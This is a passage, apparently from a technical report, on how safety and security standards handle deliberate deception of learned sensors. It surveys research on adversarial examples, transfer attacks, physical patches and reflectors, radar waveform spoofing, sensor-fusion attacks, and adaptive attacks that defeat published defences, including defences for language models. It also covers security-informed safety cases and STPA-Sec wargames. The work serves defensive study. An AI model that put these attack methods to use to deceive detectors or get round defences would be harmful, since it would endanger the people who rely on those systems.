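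An analyst who applied this draft to a missile-warning sensor should therefore list enemy decoys as a hazard, because releasing a decoy is a malevolent action and is foreseeable in wartime. But the analyst would find no requirement for how well the sensor must resist the decoy or how to test it. Meeting the SIL would show nothing about q or s.

The 2025 draft refers to malevolent action arising from a "cybersecurity risk", which IEC (2026) changed to "security risk". The broader term fits a decoy better, but it leads to the same two families of standards. Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date in *Standards Development*, so the 2010 edition remains in force.

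### Sensors that work as designed

A sensor with no broken parts or software errors can still cause an accident because it is not good enough. The radar in Greenland that detected the rising moon in 1960 was in working order, and the Soviet satellites that detected reflected sunlight in 1983 probably were too. IEC 61508 fits such cases poorly because its calculations start from failures.

Carmakers ran into the same problem when they began to automate driving. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses it by covering hazards that arise from an incomplete specification or from a sensor or algorithm that performs too poorly. The standard applies where safety depends on "proper situational awareness" from complex sensors and processing. Missile warning also depends on this kind of awareness, but the standard is only for road vehicles.

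Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They look for conditions that trigger a wrong response, such as low sun or an unusual trailer, and improve the car or restrict where it may drive. They also drive and simulate long distances to find dangerous situations that nobody had thought of. They aim to make the remaining risk acceptably small, and that risk depends on how often cars will meet each situation.

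Much of this would help the makers of a missile-warning detector. A systematic search for fires, reflections and unusual weather would probably have identified the moon as a possible cause of false alarms. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It does cover foreseeable misuse, such as a driver paying too little attention.

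Oddly, the exclusion can make coverage of a hazard depend on intent. Suppose a car brakes on a motorway because its camera mistakes a picture of a stop sign on a lorry for a real sign. ISO 21448 covers the hazard if an advertiser put the picture there, but if someone put it there to cause a crash, engineers may reasonably read the case as a security threat and leave it to others. The camera receives the same light in both cases, and the same improvement would prevent both accidents.

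The two cases differ in frequency. Engineers can estimate how often cars pass such lorries, and may decide that the risk is too small to matter. A person who wants to cause a crash can put up the picture on the busiest road. Undiscovered situations matter most here, because a long programme of ordinary driving reveals the common ones first, and an attacker can search for the rare ones that remain.

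ISO has begun a second edition, which reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its scope so far has the same exclusions.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Learned software undermines some of the evidence that aviation has relied on. With ordinary software, testers measure how much of the code their tests run, and any untested code deserves attention. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron in a neural network is active to some degree on every input. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage and show almost nothing. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement the way they can trace a line of code.

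SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked on a replacement since 2019, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its central idea is learning assurance, which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. Developers have to document where the data came from, keep training and test data apart, and check that the model still behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

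According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning in models that stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than assurance level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. If engineers classed a missed missile like a fault that destroys the aircraft, a learned warning receiver would need level A, two levels above the limit.

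The first issue also excludes information security. In July 2025, the committee approved a separate subgroup to study it. According to the presentation, the standard treats supporting hardware, including sensors, "as random hardware". A safety analysis would therefore represent a sensor by its rate of breakdowns. This is sensible for a camera that breaks, but a working sensor that receives a flare's light does not add to that rate.

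Some of the evidence that regulators want could still help against an attacker. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants applicants to state a model's sensitivity, which is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Its European counterpart, EASA, wants evidence that a model withstands small disturbances. Whether this evidence helps against an attacker depends on how applicants measure it. An average over random disturbances shows how well the model handles noise, but an attacker can use the worst disturbance that a real decoy or motor can produce. EASA also asks for numerical bounds on how well the model will perform on new data. These bounds normally assume that new data come from the same source as the test data, and an enemy can make that assumption false.

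Regulators have started with functions where an error matters little. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network complies at level D. The pilot can ignore the advice, and nobody has much to gain by corrupting it. The experience will help the FAA judge data and test results, but the FAA will learn little from it about models that someone wants to deceive.

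The standard, ED-324, is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In autumn 2026 EUROCAE's working-group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 and the group's report on information security as drafts, both with a target of 31 December.

### Functional safety and AI: TR 5469 and TS 22440

The experts responsible for IEC 61508 have been working with AI specialists on the same gap. Their first product was ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it gives information and sets no requirements. According to the report, mature functional-safety standards did not deal with AI, and some forbade it.

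TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and check class I technology under existing standards. Class II technology does not fit those standards, but developers can identify additional methods that would give it the necessary properties. For class III, nobody has found sufficient methods. A small model with a few inputs that engineers understand might belong to class I. A deep network that finds launches in infrared images would belong to class II at best.

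The report addresses deliberate deception in a clause on resilience to "adversarial and intentional malicious inputs". The clause takes up less than two pages, including a part on adversarial machine learning. Other clauses describe protections that might help against both accidents and attacks. One is a supervision function, a simpler and more conventional program that keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits. For a warning sensor, it might reject a track that accelerates faster than any missile can, though an enemy could get round this, just as repeaters got round the acceleration limit on a radar's range gate.

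ISO/IEC also warns that learned models can overemphasise common data and overlook rare but critical conditions. Missile-warning recordings make this error more likely because they contain many harmless scenes and few launches. The British standards catalogue still listed ISO/IEC's report as current in August 2026.

Its successor, TS 22440, is to turn some of this into requirements. It has three parts.

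| Part | Content | Known status |
|---|---|---|
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements, for use with existing functional-safety standards | Draft |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance, including how security threats can affect safety | Draft |
| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Committee draft; comments closed 11 April 2026 |

The proposal for the second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, calls for "general considerations" on security threats. The scope of the first part, as given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, does not mention such threats. If the final texts keep this arrangement, developers will have advice about attackers but may not be required to show that a detector resists them. ISO/IEC had not yet finished the examples, so it is too early to know whether any will involve an adversary.

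The missing specification also affects IEC 61508. In the 2025 draft of the third edition, the standard applies directly to class I software, but to class II software only together with TS 22440. It makes no provision for class III software, although the computer running it can have a SIL. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise SIL 3 hardware for a learned detector that meets no SIL.

### Whether a decoy falls between the standards

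Safety engineers have good reasons for leaving attackers to security specialists. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, proposes a method for keeping the requirements and certification of the two fields as separate as possible, and Braband (2023) defends the separation again. One reason is that a security team may need to correct a weakness within days, while a safety approval applies to a fixed version that assessors may have spent months examining. People would delay corrections if each one reopened the approval, and the approval would lose its value if assessors accepted corrections without examining them.

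The arithmetic is another reason to assess attacks separately from accidental failures. Suppose two sensors fail together 5 times in 100,000 demands, and an analyst adds a guessed probability of attack. A guess of 1 in a million hardly changes the total, but a guess of 1 in 1,000 raises it about twentyfold. That larger total would look as solid as the failure data but would depend almost entirely on the guess. IEC 62443 avoids this problem by grading protection according to the skill, resources and motivation of the attacker it should stop, without estimating how often attacks will occur.

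A white paper on functional safety from BSI, the British standards body, warns that functional safety and security developed separately and made largely incompatible assumptions. People may therefore overlook a threat or assume that it belongs to the other field, and then feel safer than they are.

For a missile-warning sensor, the danger depends on how the attack arrives.

| Attack | Usual security control | Likely effect of the control |
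|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the detector's software | Access control and signed updates | Strong protection |
| Someone sends a forged warning over a data link | Cryptographic authentication | Strong protection |
| Someone tampers with training recordings | Limits on who may change data | Partial, because an enemy can also stage a scene for an honest sensor to record |
| A laser or jammer blinds the sensor | None that acts on incoming light or radio waves | None |
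| A decoy or altered motor imitates something else | None that acts on incoming light or radio waves | None |

Security controls mostly establish who sent data and whether anyone has changed it. They work well for the cases in the first two rows, and cryptographic authentication would have stopped the kind of forgery that NORAD's checksum could not. An infrared image of a decoy passes these checks because it comes from the right sensor and nobody has altered it.

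In civil aviation, EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* directs applicants to assess "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" that could make an aircraft unsafe. The companion industry standard, DO-326A, defines that term to exclude physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. An applicant could therefore complete both the safety and the security assessments without testing a sensor against a jammer or a decoy.

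This gap is partly understandable. The civil standards were written for factories, trains, cars and airliners, whose owners seldom face an enemy with flares, and military buyers have had their own requirements for jamming and decoys. The gap matters when a buyer takes a civil certificate as evidence that a sensor will work in a war.

Separation is also harder to maintain with learned detectors. In a conventional system, engineers can put the security and safety functions in separate boxes and update the security functions without changing the safety function. When an adversarial example deceives a learned detector, the weakness is in the decision rule, which is also the safety function. Developers have to retrain the detector to remove the weakness. Security specialists want that correction quickly, but safety assessors need time to examine it.

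## Experiments on deceiving learned detectors, 2013 to 2026

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues made changes too small for people to see in photographs that a neural network had classified correctly. The network misclassified the altered photographs, labeling a school bus as an ostrich in one case. Smith and Ingram (2025) reproduce this example in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories. By 2020 researchers had published thousands of papers on such attacks, most of them on digitally altered ordinary photographs. Deceiving a missile-warning sensor requires real light or radio waves, so only some of these results carry over.

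### Why small changes add up

The rules engineers wrote for warning receivers used a few measurements, such as bearing, colour and rate of brightening. An enemy can change these only by changing how the missile flies or burns. A learned detector may use thousands of pixel values, each of which affects the score a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that having many such inputs is enough to make a model easy to deceive.

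Their argument is easiest to follow for a detector whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does the most damage by moving every input up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays tiny.

In the imaginary warning system described earlier, harmless candidates score 0 on average, launches score 5, and the threshold is 3.72. If the system adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a noise of 1 and a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, the noise in the total is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, as before. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.05, a twentieth of its noise, in whichever direction lowers the score reduces the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. A launch then scores 0 on average, like a harmless candidate, and exceeds the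 threshold one time in 10,000 instead of nine times in ten. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.05, so a detector can pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

A deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum when the changes to its input are small. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate the weights in that sum.

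Engineers also add up many inputs, for example when a radar sums a hundred echoes. But they choose the weights to match the echo, so an enemy can lower the sum only by weakening or cancelling the echo. A training algorithm instead gives weight to any pattern that helped it separate the recordings. Ilyas and colleagues studied such patterns in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They slightly altered pictures so that a network mistook dogs for cats, for example, then labelled those pictures "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures altered and relabelled in this way. To a person, nearly all the labels were wrong. Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the faint patterns must have been real clues to what ordinary photographs show.

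In recordings of missile launches, such a clue might be a slight flicker that most of the recorded motors happened to share. The flicker would be a valid clue until an enemy built a motor without it.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

An enemy will seldom have a copy of the detector it wants to deceive, but it can train a substitute for the same task, design an attack on the substitute, and hope that the attack transfers to the real detector. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many altered pictures deceived networks other than the one they were designed for. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that this happens because models trained on similar data learn many of the same faint patterns.

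In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of the risk to US military systems, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small network to sort tiny colour pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, which it did with 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with five levels of knowledge about the model, changing every pixel digitally.

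| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless. A full leak of the model would have lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, and keeping the model secret reduced that drop by only 10 points.

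Secrecy may help more in practice. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the pictures in their collection were so alike that the attacker's substitute closely resembled the original network. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the original network's accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 20%. A foreign government has no recordings from American warning satellites, so its substitute could differ much more. But it has better data on its own missiles than the United States does.

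They also tried two defences. In one, the owner trains several models on separate parts of the data and replaces the current one if somebody steals it. Models trained on a third of the data were easier to fool, each falling to between 10% and 12% accuracy under an attack that left the full model at 18%. In the other, the owner shuffles the pixels in a secret order before they enter the network. The attacks became much less effective, but the network's ordinary accuracy dropped by 20%. The protection would also end if the attacker learned the order, just as changing frequency stops protecting a radar once the jammer can predict the sequence.

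Radar researchers have since tested transfer on signals. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, attacked networks that identify the kind of jamming a radar is receiving. A "cognitive" radar, which adapts to its surroundings, could use such a network to choose its ECCM. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this sort, in which one network recognises three kinds of jamming and another picks a waveform to resist it. A jammer that disguised its signal as a different kind could lead such a radar to choose the wrong ECCM.

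Xing and colleagues tested attacks on nine networks of very different designs, using ten kinds of simulated jamming. The networks recognised at least 98% of the unaltered signals. The attacker could change each value by at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Attacks designed on one network deceived the other eight 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier method. Attacks designed on convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, deceived networks that process a signal in sequence 77% of the time. They deceived transformers, which compare all parts of a signal with one another, 53% of the time.

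An attack designed on a substitute network can fit that network too closely to work well on others. One older method succeeded 93% of the time against the network it was designed on, but only 44% of the time against the others. The new method, by Xing and colleagues, succeeded 85% and 67% of the time, respectively. They designed it to survive the random delays, phase shifts and noise that a real transmission would undergo, which also made it depend less on the details of one network.

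Researchers still do not fully understand how attacks built on one network transfer to another. In one comparison, a new method deceived the second network 96% of the time and a rival method 78%, even though the rival more closely matched that network's responses to small changes. One would expect the closer match to transfer better.

All these signals were simulated, and the networks had no special defence. The networks also seem to have been trained on the same set of signals, which makes transfer easier than it would be between two countries that collect their own data.

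### Hiding a Jeep, a tank and a voice

An enemy who cannot access the computer that processes an image has to alter the object itself. Researchers had shown by 2018 that this can work. They 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made a neural network classify it as a rifle. RAND tested whether such alterations would work at the distances of military surveillance.

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through woodland and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They had full knowledge of three detectors and designed printed patches to stop them from finding the Jeep. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches distracted the detectors only when the drone was low, because the camera could not make out the pattern from above about 100 feet. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work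 from realistic distances, which would limit its use to stationary objects.

A patch also has to work all the time. At 30 frames a second, a patch that hid the Jeep in 99% of frames would still let the detector find it every 3.3 seconds on average (1 / (30 × 0.01)) if the failures were independent. They probably aren't, because consecutive frames look almost the same, so the gaps between detections could be much longer. The experiment was also rough, since two of the detectors were trained on satellite images of towns, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

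A missile-warning satellite detects a missile as little more than a point of light, so the limit of 100 feet does not apply, and no printed pattern could affect the satellite from any useful distance. An enemy would have to alter how the point's brightness and colour change over time, which the satellite can measure.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that return a radar's signal strongly. A reflector one foot wide can look as large on radar as 500 square metres. The detector had to find vehicles in radar images and identify each as one of ten military types. It was scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

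| Radar images | Score |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| Reflectors placed at random | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| The same, after retraining on such images | 56 |

Retraining the detector removed nearly all the harm from reflectors that the defender already knew about. Zhang and colleagues did not then redesign the reflectors to defeat the retrained detector. They expected that large enough reflectors would hide a vehicle regardless of training, but still thought reflectors a poor choice because a cluster of bright spots shows the other side where to look.

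In the third experiment, a network identified the speaker correctly in 82% of Mandarin recordings. A sophisticated attack that adds nearly inaudible noise reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to corrupt transcripts, not to prevent speaker identification. But the result fits the experience of radar and infrared engineers, whose sensors often failed against simple noise and foil.

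Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to military AI than academic research implies. Smith and Ingram also warn that such attacks may fail in real situations, and think an attacker who can get access to the computer will often find it more practical to break into it. The evidence on hiding vehicles from aircraft supports these conclusions, but Zhang and colleagues say this may change. During their work, other researchers published an attack on speaker recognition that succeeded over the air 70% to 100% of the time, although only in quiet laboratories.

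A more serious gap for missile warning is that the study covered only attacks that hide objects. Partly for lack of time and money, it left out false targets, which are the attacks that can set off a false warning. False targets are also easier to make in some ways. Someone hiding a missile has to alter it without spoiling its flight, but someone making a false target can choose any source, place and time. A false target that stayed on the ground could be as large as a football field.

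Zhang and colleagues point out that false targets give the defender examples to train on. Those examples help against a second attempt, but a government with a few minutes to respond to an apparent attack may not be able to learn from the first attempt in time.

### Infrared detectors trained with thermal physics

Neither the RAND team nor the 2026 teams discussed below tested a missile-warning detector, so evidence about such detectors has to come from similar sensors. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) concerns infrared cameras that look for people and vehicles in streets. Researchers had already deceived this kind of detector with a pattern of warm light bulbs in 2021 and with clothing that masked body heat in patches in 2022.

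The defence builds on adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered images. Zhao and colleagues added a rule from physics. The brightness of a car or a person in an infrared image changes with the weather and the time of day, but which of them is brighter changes much less. They therefore compared the true order of brightness in each image with the order implied by the detector's answers. The comparison gives a rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if the orders agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Each image then counted in training in proportion to

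1 − log(0.5ρ + 1)

This is about 0.6 when the order is right and 1.7 when it is completely reversed, so the detector learned nearly three times as much from an image whose heat order it had reversed as from one it had ordered correctly. A second factor gave more weight to pairs of objects whose order seldom changes.

The attackers had a full copy of the detector and changed the images digitally, by up to 3% of the brightness range in most of the tests. The scores below, again from 0 to 100, are for one widely used detector, YOLO-v8, on one set of images.

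| Test | Ordinary training | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| Attack on what the object is | 12.1 | 70.6 |
| Attack on where the object is | 12.7 | 67.1 |
| An attack not used in training | 11.9 | 71.2 |
| Random noise | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Blur | 57.3 | 52.4 |

The improvement under attack was very large, and it also appeared on two other image sets and with other detectors. Most of it came from adversarial training in general. The version without the physics scored 58 to 62 under attack, so the physics added roughly 6 to 11 points.

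The defence lowers the detector's score on unaltered images by nearly 8 points. In a warning system, that loss would mean more missed launches or false warnings throughout peacetime. The defended detector also handles blur worse than the ordinary one, and blur now harms it more than any of the calculated attacks. An enemy who could choose between them would blur the image, which also requires no knowledge of the model.

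The physics protects less against flares and other hot decoys than the scores suggest. It helps when an altered image shows heat that the scene could not have produced, but a flare produces real heat and changes a few pixels by far more than 3%. Seeker designers had the same problem when flare makers learned to match an aircraft's colours.

### False images on radar

*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) covers scanners like those used to find weapons under airport passengers' clothes. The scanner moves a small radar across a surface and computes an image from the echoes collected at thousands of positions. A second radar near the passenger can transmit signals that the computer processes as if they were echoes.

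The researchers used two real radars and an object 23 cm away to record about 40,000 attack signals. Cheap hardware could not keep the attacker synchronized with the scanner for a whole image, so they simulated the attacks from these recordings. They assumed that the attacker knew the scanner's position, timing and waveform at every moment, and might own an identical scanner.

Dorje and colleagues compared five classical imaging algorithms with five learned ones under two attacks, one meant to hide the object and the other to replace it with a different one. When they limited the attacker to a tenth of the scanner's power, the average similarity between images was as follows, where 1 means identical.

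| Attack and algorithms | Similarity to the true image | Similarity to the attacker's image |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the object, classical | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Hide the object, learned | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Replace the object, classical | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Replace the object, learned | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The learned algorithms were harder to deceive than the classical ones, which surprised the researchers. Attackers with unlimited power could still deceive them, but hiding an object took 4.6 times the scanner's power on average, compared with 0.23 times for the classical algorithms. One learned algorithm that needed 12.5 times the scanner's power raised the learned algorithms' average considerably, and the median of the five was 2.2 times.

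The classical algorithms are easy to deceive. The most basic one multiplies the received signals by a fixed table of numbers, so the image of an echo plus a false signal is exactly the sum of their separate images. An attacker can spoof it by subtracting the real object and adding a false one, without exploiting any mistake in the algorithm.

Learning itself may not have made the scanners safer, for two reasons. First, three of the learned algorithms worked only on simulated data. Second, the attack has to search for a good signal, which is straightforward for a weighted sum but much harder for a deep network, so the search may have missed better attacks on the learned algorithms. Dorje and colleagues did not test a defence, but the first one they suggest is to authenticate or randomise the waveform. Radar designers have long changed frequency at random for the same purpose.

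An owner can also add a second kind of sensor, as American missile warning does with radar and infrared. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five algorithms that combine data from a car's camera and radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. The researchers simulated attacks on recorded drives, altering one sensor's data at a time without knowledge of the models.

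The strongest blur tested on the camera's images reduced one object detector's score by about 25%. Adding half as many false radar points as there were real ones reduced it by about 7%, and removing 70% of the radar points reduced it by about 3%. The gap between the effects of blur and radar errors was larger for distance estimates. Vertical blur made one algorithm's average error five times as large, while the false radar points increased it by less than 2%.

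Zhou and colleagues explain that these algorithms rely mainly on the camera. Several first find objects with the camera, then discard radar points that match none of them. The cars therefore ignored most false radar targets, but when the camera failed, the radar could do little to correct it. A second sensor gives much less protection if the algorithm has learned to treat it as a supplement. In a warning system, engineers could measure this reliance by deceiving each sensor in turn and checking how much the final output changes.

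The false radar points were not designed to match anything the camera recorded, and nobody attacked both sensors together. An enemy who wanted to trigger a false warning would try to make the two sensors' readings match.

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

In most of these experiments, the defence was developed in response to the attack, but in a war the enemy would then respond to the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how much this matters in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all supposed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model, and broke six completely and one partly.

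An attacker normally calculates how each small change to the input would move the model's score. The seven defences all disrupted this calculation, for example by rounding the input or adding randomness, but did not remove the inputs that deceive the model. The usual attacks could not find those inputs, so the defences appeared to work. Athalye and colleagues worked around the disruption in each case and found the deceptive inputs. Adversarial training, which does not depend on disrupting the calculation, held up.

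Defenders responded by designing attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen of the published defences they examined, although most of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. This shows that inventors are poor judges of their own work, even when they know what to look for, which is much the same reason that DOT&E exists. The result does not mean that every defence fails, because the thirteen were not picked at random.

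The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that defeated twelve defences for these models, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have survived years of determined attack, and it reduces the harm but does not remove it.

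By this standard, the infrared defence is more credible than RAND's retrained radar detector. Zhao and colleagues calculated their attacks on the defended model itself, and their method has no step that would make that calculation unreliable. But several of the attacks ran for only ten steps, and they chose the version of the detector to test partly for its resistance to one of the attacks. An independent team that spent months attacking the defended detector would probably lower its scores somewhat. The team would also test it with real heat sources, which is the kind of work that red teams such as SABER's are meant to do.

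### What a guarantee covers

Some researchers avoid the contest by proving that no attack of a certain size can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known method, randomised smoothing, in 2019. The detector makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all noisy copies would get the winning answer, then no change to the image with a length below

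R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The proof holds for every attack within that length, including those that nobody has invented.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 for dark to 1 for fully bright, σ is 0.5, and 99% of the copies agree. Then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. In an image of 10,000 pixels, an attacker could change every pixel by 0.01 without effect, since the length of the change would be 1. But a flare that turned two dark pixels fully bright would make a change of length √2, or about 1.41, which the guarantee would not cover.

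On a standard set of photographs with a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of the images against changes of length 0.5. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the images harder to classify.

Other guarantees cover any change, however large, within a small patch of the image, which is closer to what a decoy does. But a distant missile may fill only a few pixels, and a patch that covers all of them removes the only evidence of it. No algorithm could then guarantee detection without another sensor or earlier images.

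Both kinds of guarantee mean that the answer will stay the same, which is useful only if it was right to begin with. If a detector mistakes a new decoy for a missile, a certificate may prove that it will make the same mistake when the decoy looks slightly different. A decoy is a new object in the scene, and its image may not be close to any harmless image that the owner has certified.

A guarantee in physical terms would be more useful to a buyer, for example that no flare below a certain size and between certain temperatures can trigger a warning. To prove it, engineers would need a model of how every such flare looks to the sensor through the atmosphere. Errors in that model, like the missing ultraviolet in Glover and colleagues' simulated flares, would undermine the proof.

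## Putting attackers into a safety argument, 2010s to 2026

Since about 2010, engineers have developed several methods for analysing accidents and attacks together. Northrop Grumman's missile-warning software marks doubtful tracks for an operator to check. To see how the methods differ, suppose a later version discards those tracks instead. Each month it receives 5,000 tracks, discards about 4,900 and passes the rest to the operators. It mistakenly discards 1% of real launches, and an enemy would want to raise that share.

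### Adding attackers to a safety case

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) took a simplified safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump and worked out how the case would change if someone might attack the device. The main claim is that the device works properly in use. Supporting claims cover how staff configure it, how well they know it, and whether the supplier delivered the device that the assessors examined.

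Attackers affect most of these claims. The main claim now needs a description of the attackers and their resources. Claims about the future have to cover hostile acts as well as breakdowns, and owners may have to replace equipment sooner because attackers' abilities improve. The claim about delivery becomes harder to support, since an enemy might alter the device on its way to the buyer. The evidence also needs protection, because a malicious software tool could hide the errors it finds.

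The original claim for the filter might be that it discards at most 1% of real launches. A security-informed version would be that this limit holds even if the enemy has read everything public about the filter and can alter its own rocket motors. Bloomfield and colleagues would add a claim that the system does not leak information useful to an attacker. For example, if a government announces every foreign test launch it detects, the enemy can work out which of its modified missiles the filter discarded.

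The method distinguishes threats the design must withstand from those the designers dismissed or never thought of. The system should be able to recover from the second kind and adapt. In a later article, *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) point out that designers often make trains and power plants stop when something goes wrong, which lets an attacker stop them at will. Stopping may also be unsafe. University of York guidance on an autonomous vehicle gives the example of false data that triggers the emergency brake in the middle of a road junction. A warning filter that passes every uncertain track to the operators has the same problem. It is safer against accidents, but an enemy could swamp the operators with uncertain tracks.

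Engineers still have to find the evidence that a safety case organises. Netkachova and Bloomfield want them to define attacks by capability and frequency, and to justify that these represent realistic attacks. Engineers can't fully justify this when an enemy keeps its best decoy secret. Netkachova and Bloomfield also want a separate argument that any simulation resembles the real system. In 2013 the security researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to show how someone might take over an airliner with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield say that a proper safety case would have shown the simulation to be unrealistic.

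Practical guidance has come slowly. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, published a framework for combined safety and security arguments in *Security Informed Safety* (2025) because there was little guidance on how to structure them. A UK government advisory, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025), reported that nobody had yet produced worked examples of integrating safety work with the government's "Secure by Design" approach.

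### Working back from the losses

William Young and Nancy Leveson presented STPA-Sec in 2013 as an extension of STPA, a safety analysis method. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so a system can be unsafe even if none of its parts has broken. In STPA-Sec, analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and consider attackers last.

Analysts list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and with what information. For every command in the diagram, they consider four ways it could be unsafe.

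| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the filter |
|---|---|
| It happens when it should not | The filter discards a real launch |
| It does not happen when it should | The filter passes thousands of harmless tracks, and operators overlook the real one |
| It happens too early or too late | The filter holds a real track until a warning would be useless |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The filter keeps discarding tracks from an area after a fire there has gone out |

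The analysts look for causes only after that. An unusual motor, a faulty update and a deliberate disguise could all make the filter discard a real launch, and one improvement might deal with all three. This order avoids the odd result in ISO 21448, where a hazard can fall outside the standard because someone caused it on purpose.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame that tested the method at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In the game, a swarm of drones guarded a base, and AI let one person supervise them all. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The attacking team had only an outsider's knowledge of the system and used a modified version of the method to plan its attacks.

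The attackers devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly. In one, the attackers created ambiguous signals to draw the drones away from the real threat, which worked because the drones automatically investigated such signals. In another, they disguised themselves as friendly forces, but this failed because real friendly forces carried machine-readable tags. The teams could not tell whether adversarial patches would hide an intruder, and concluded that this needed practical testing.

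This single exercise provides little evidence about how often such attacks would succeed against real drones, but it shows that defenders can use the method and still miss about half of what another group thinks of. The attackers' list was probably incomplete too.

STPA-Sec produces no failure rates, so a buyer cannot use it alone to decide whether the filter is good enough. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the method for overlooking security problems that are not safety problems, such as breaches of data confidentiality. A leaked copy of the filter would harm nobody at first, but the enemy could use it to design a disguise.

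### Assuming that the security works

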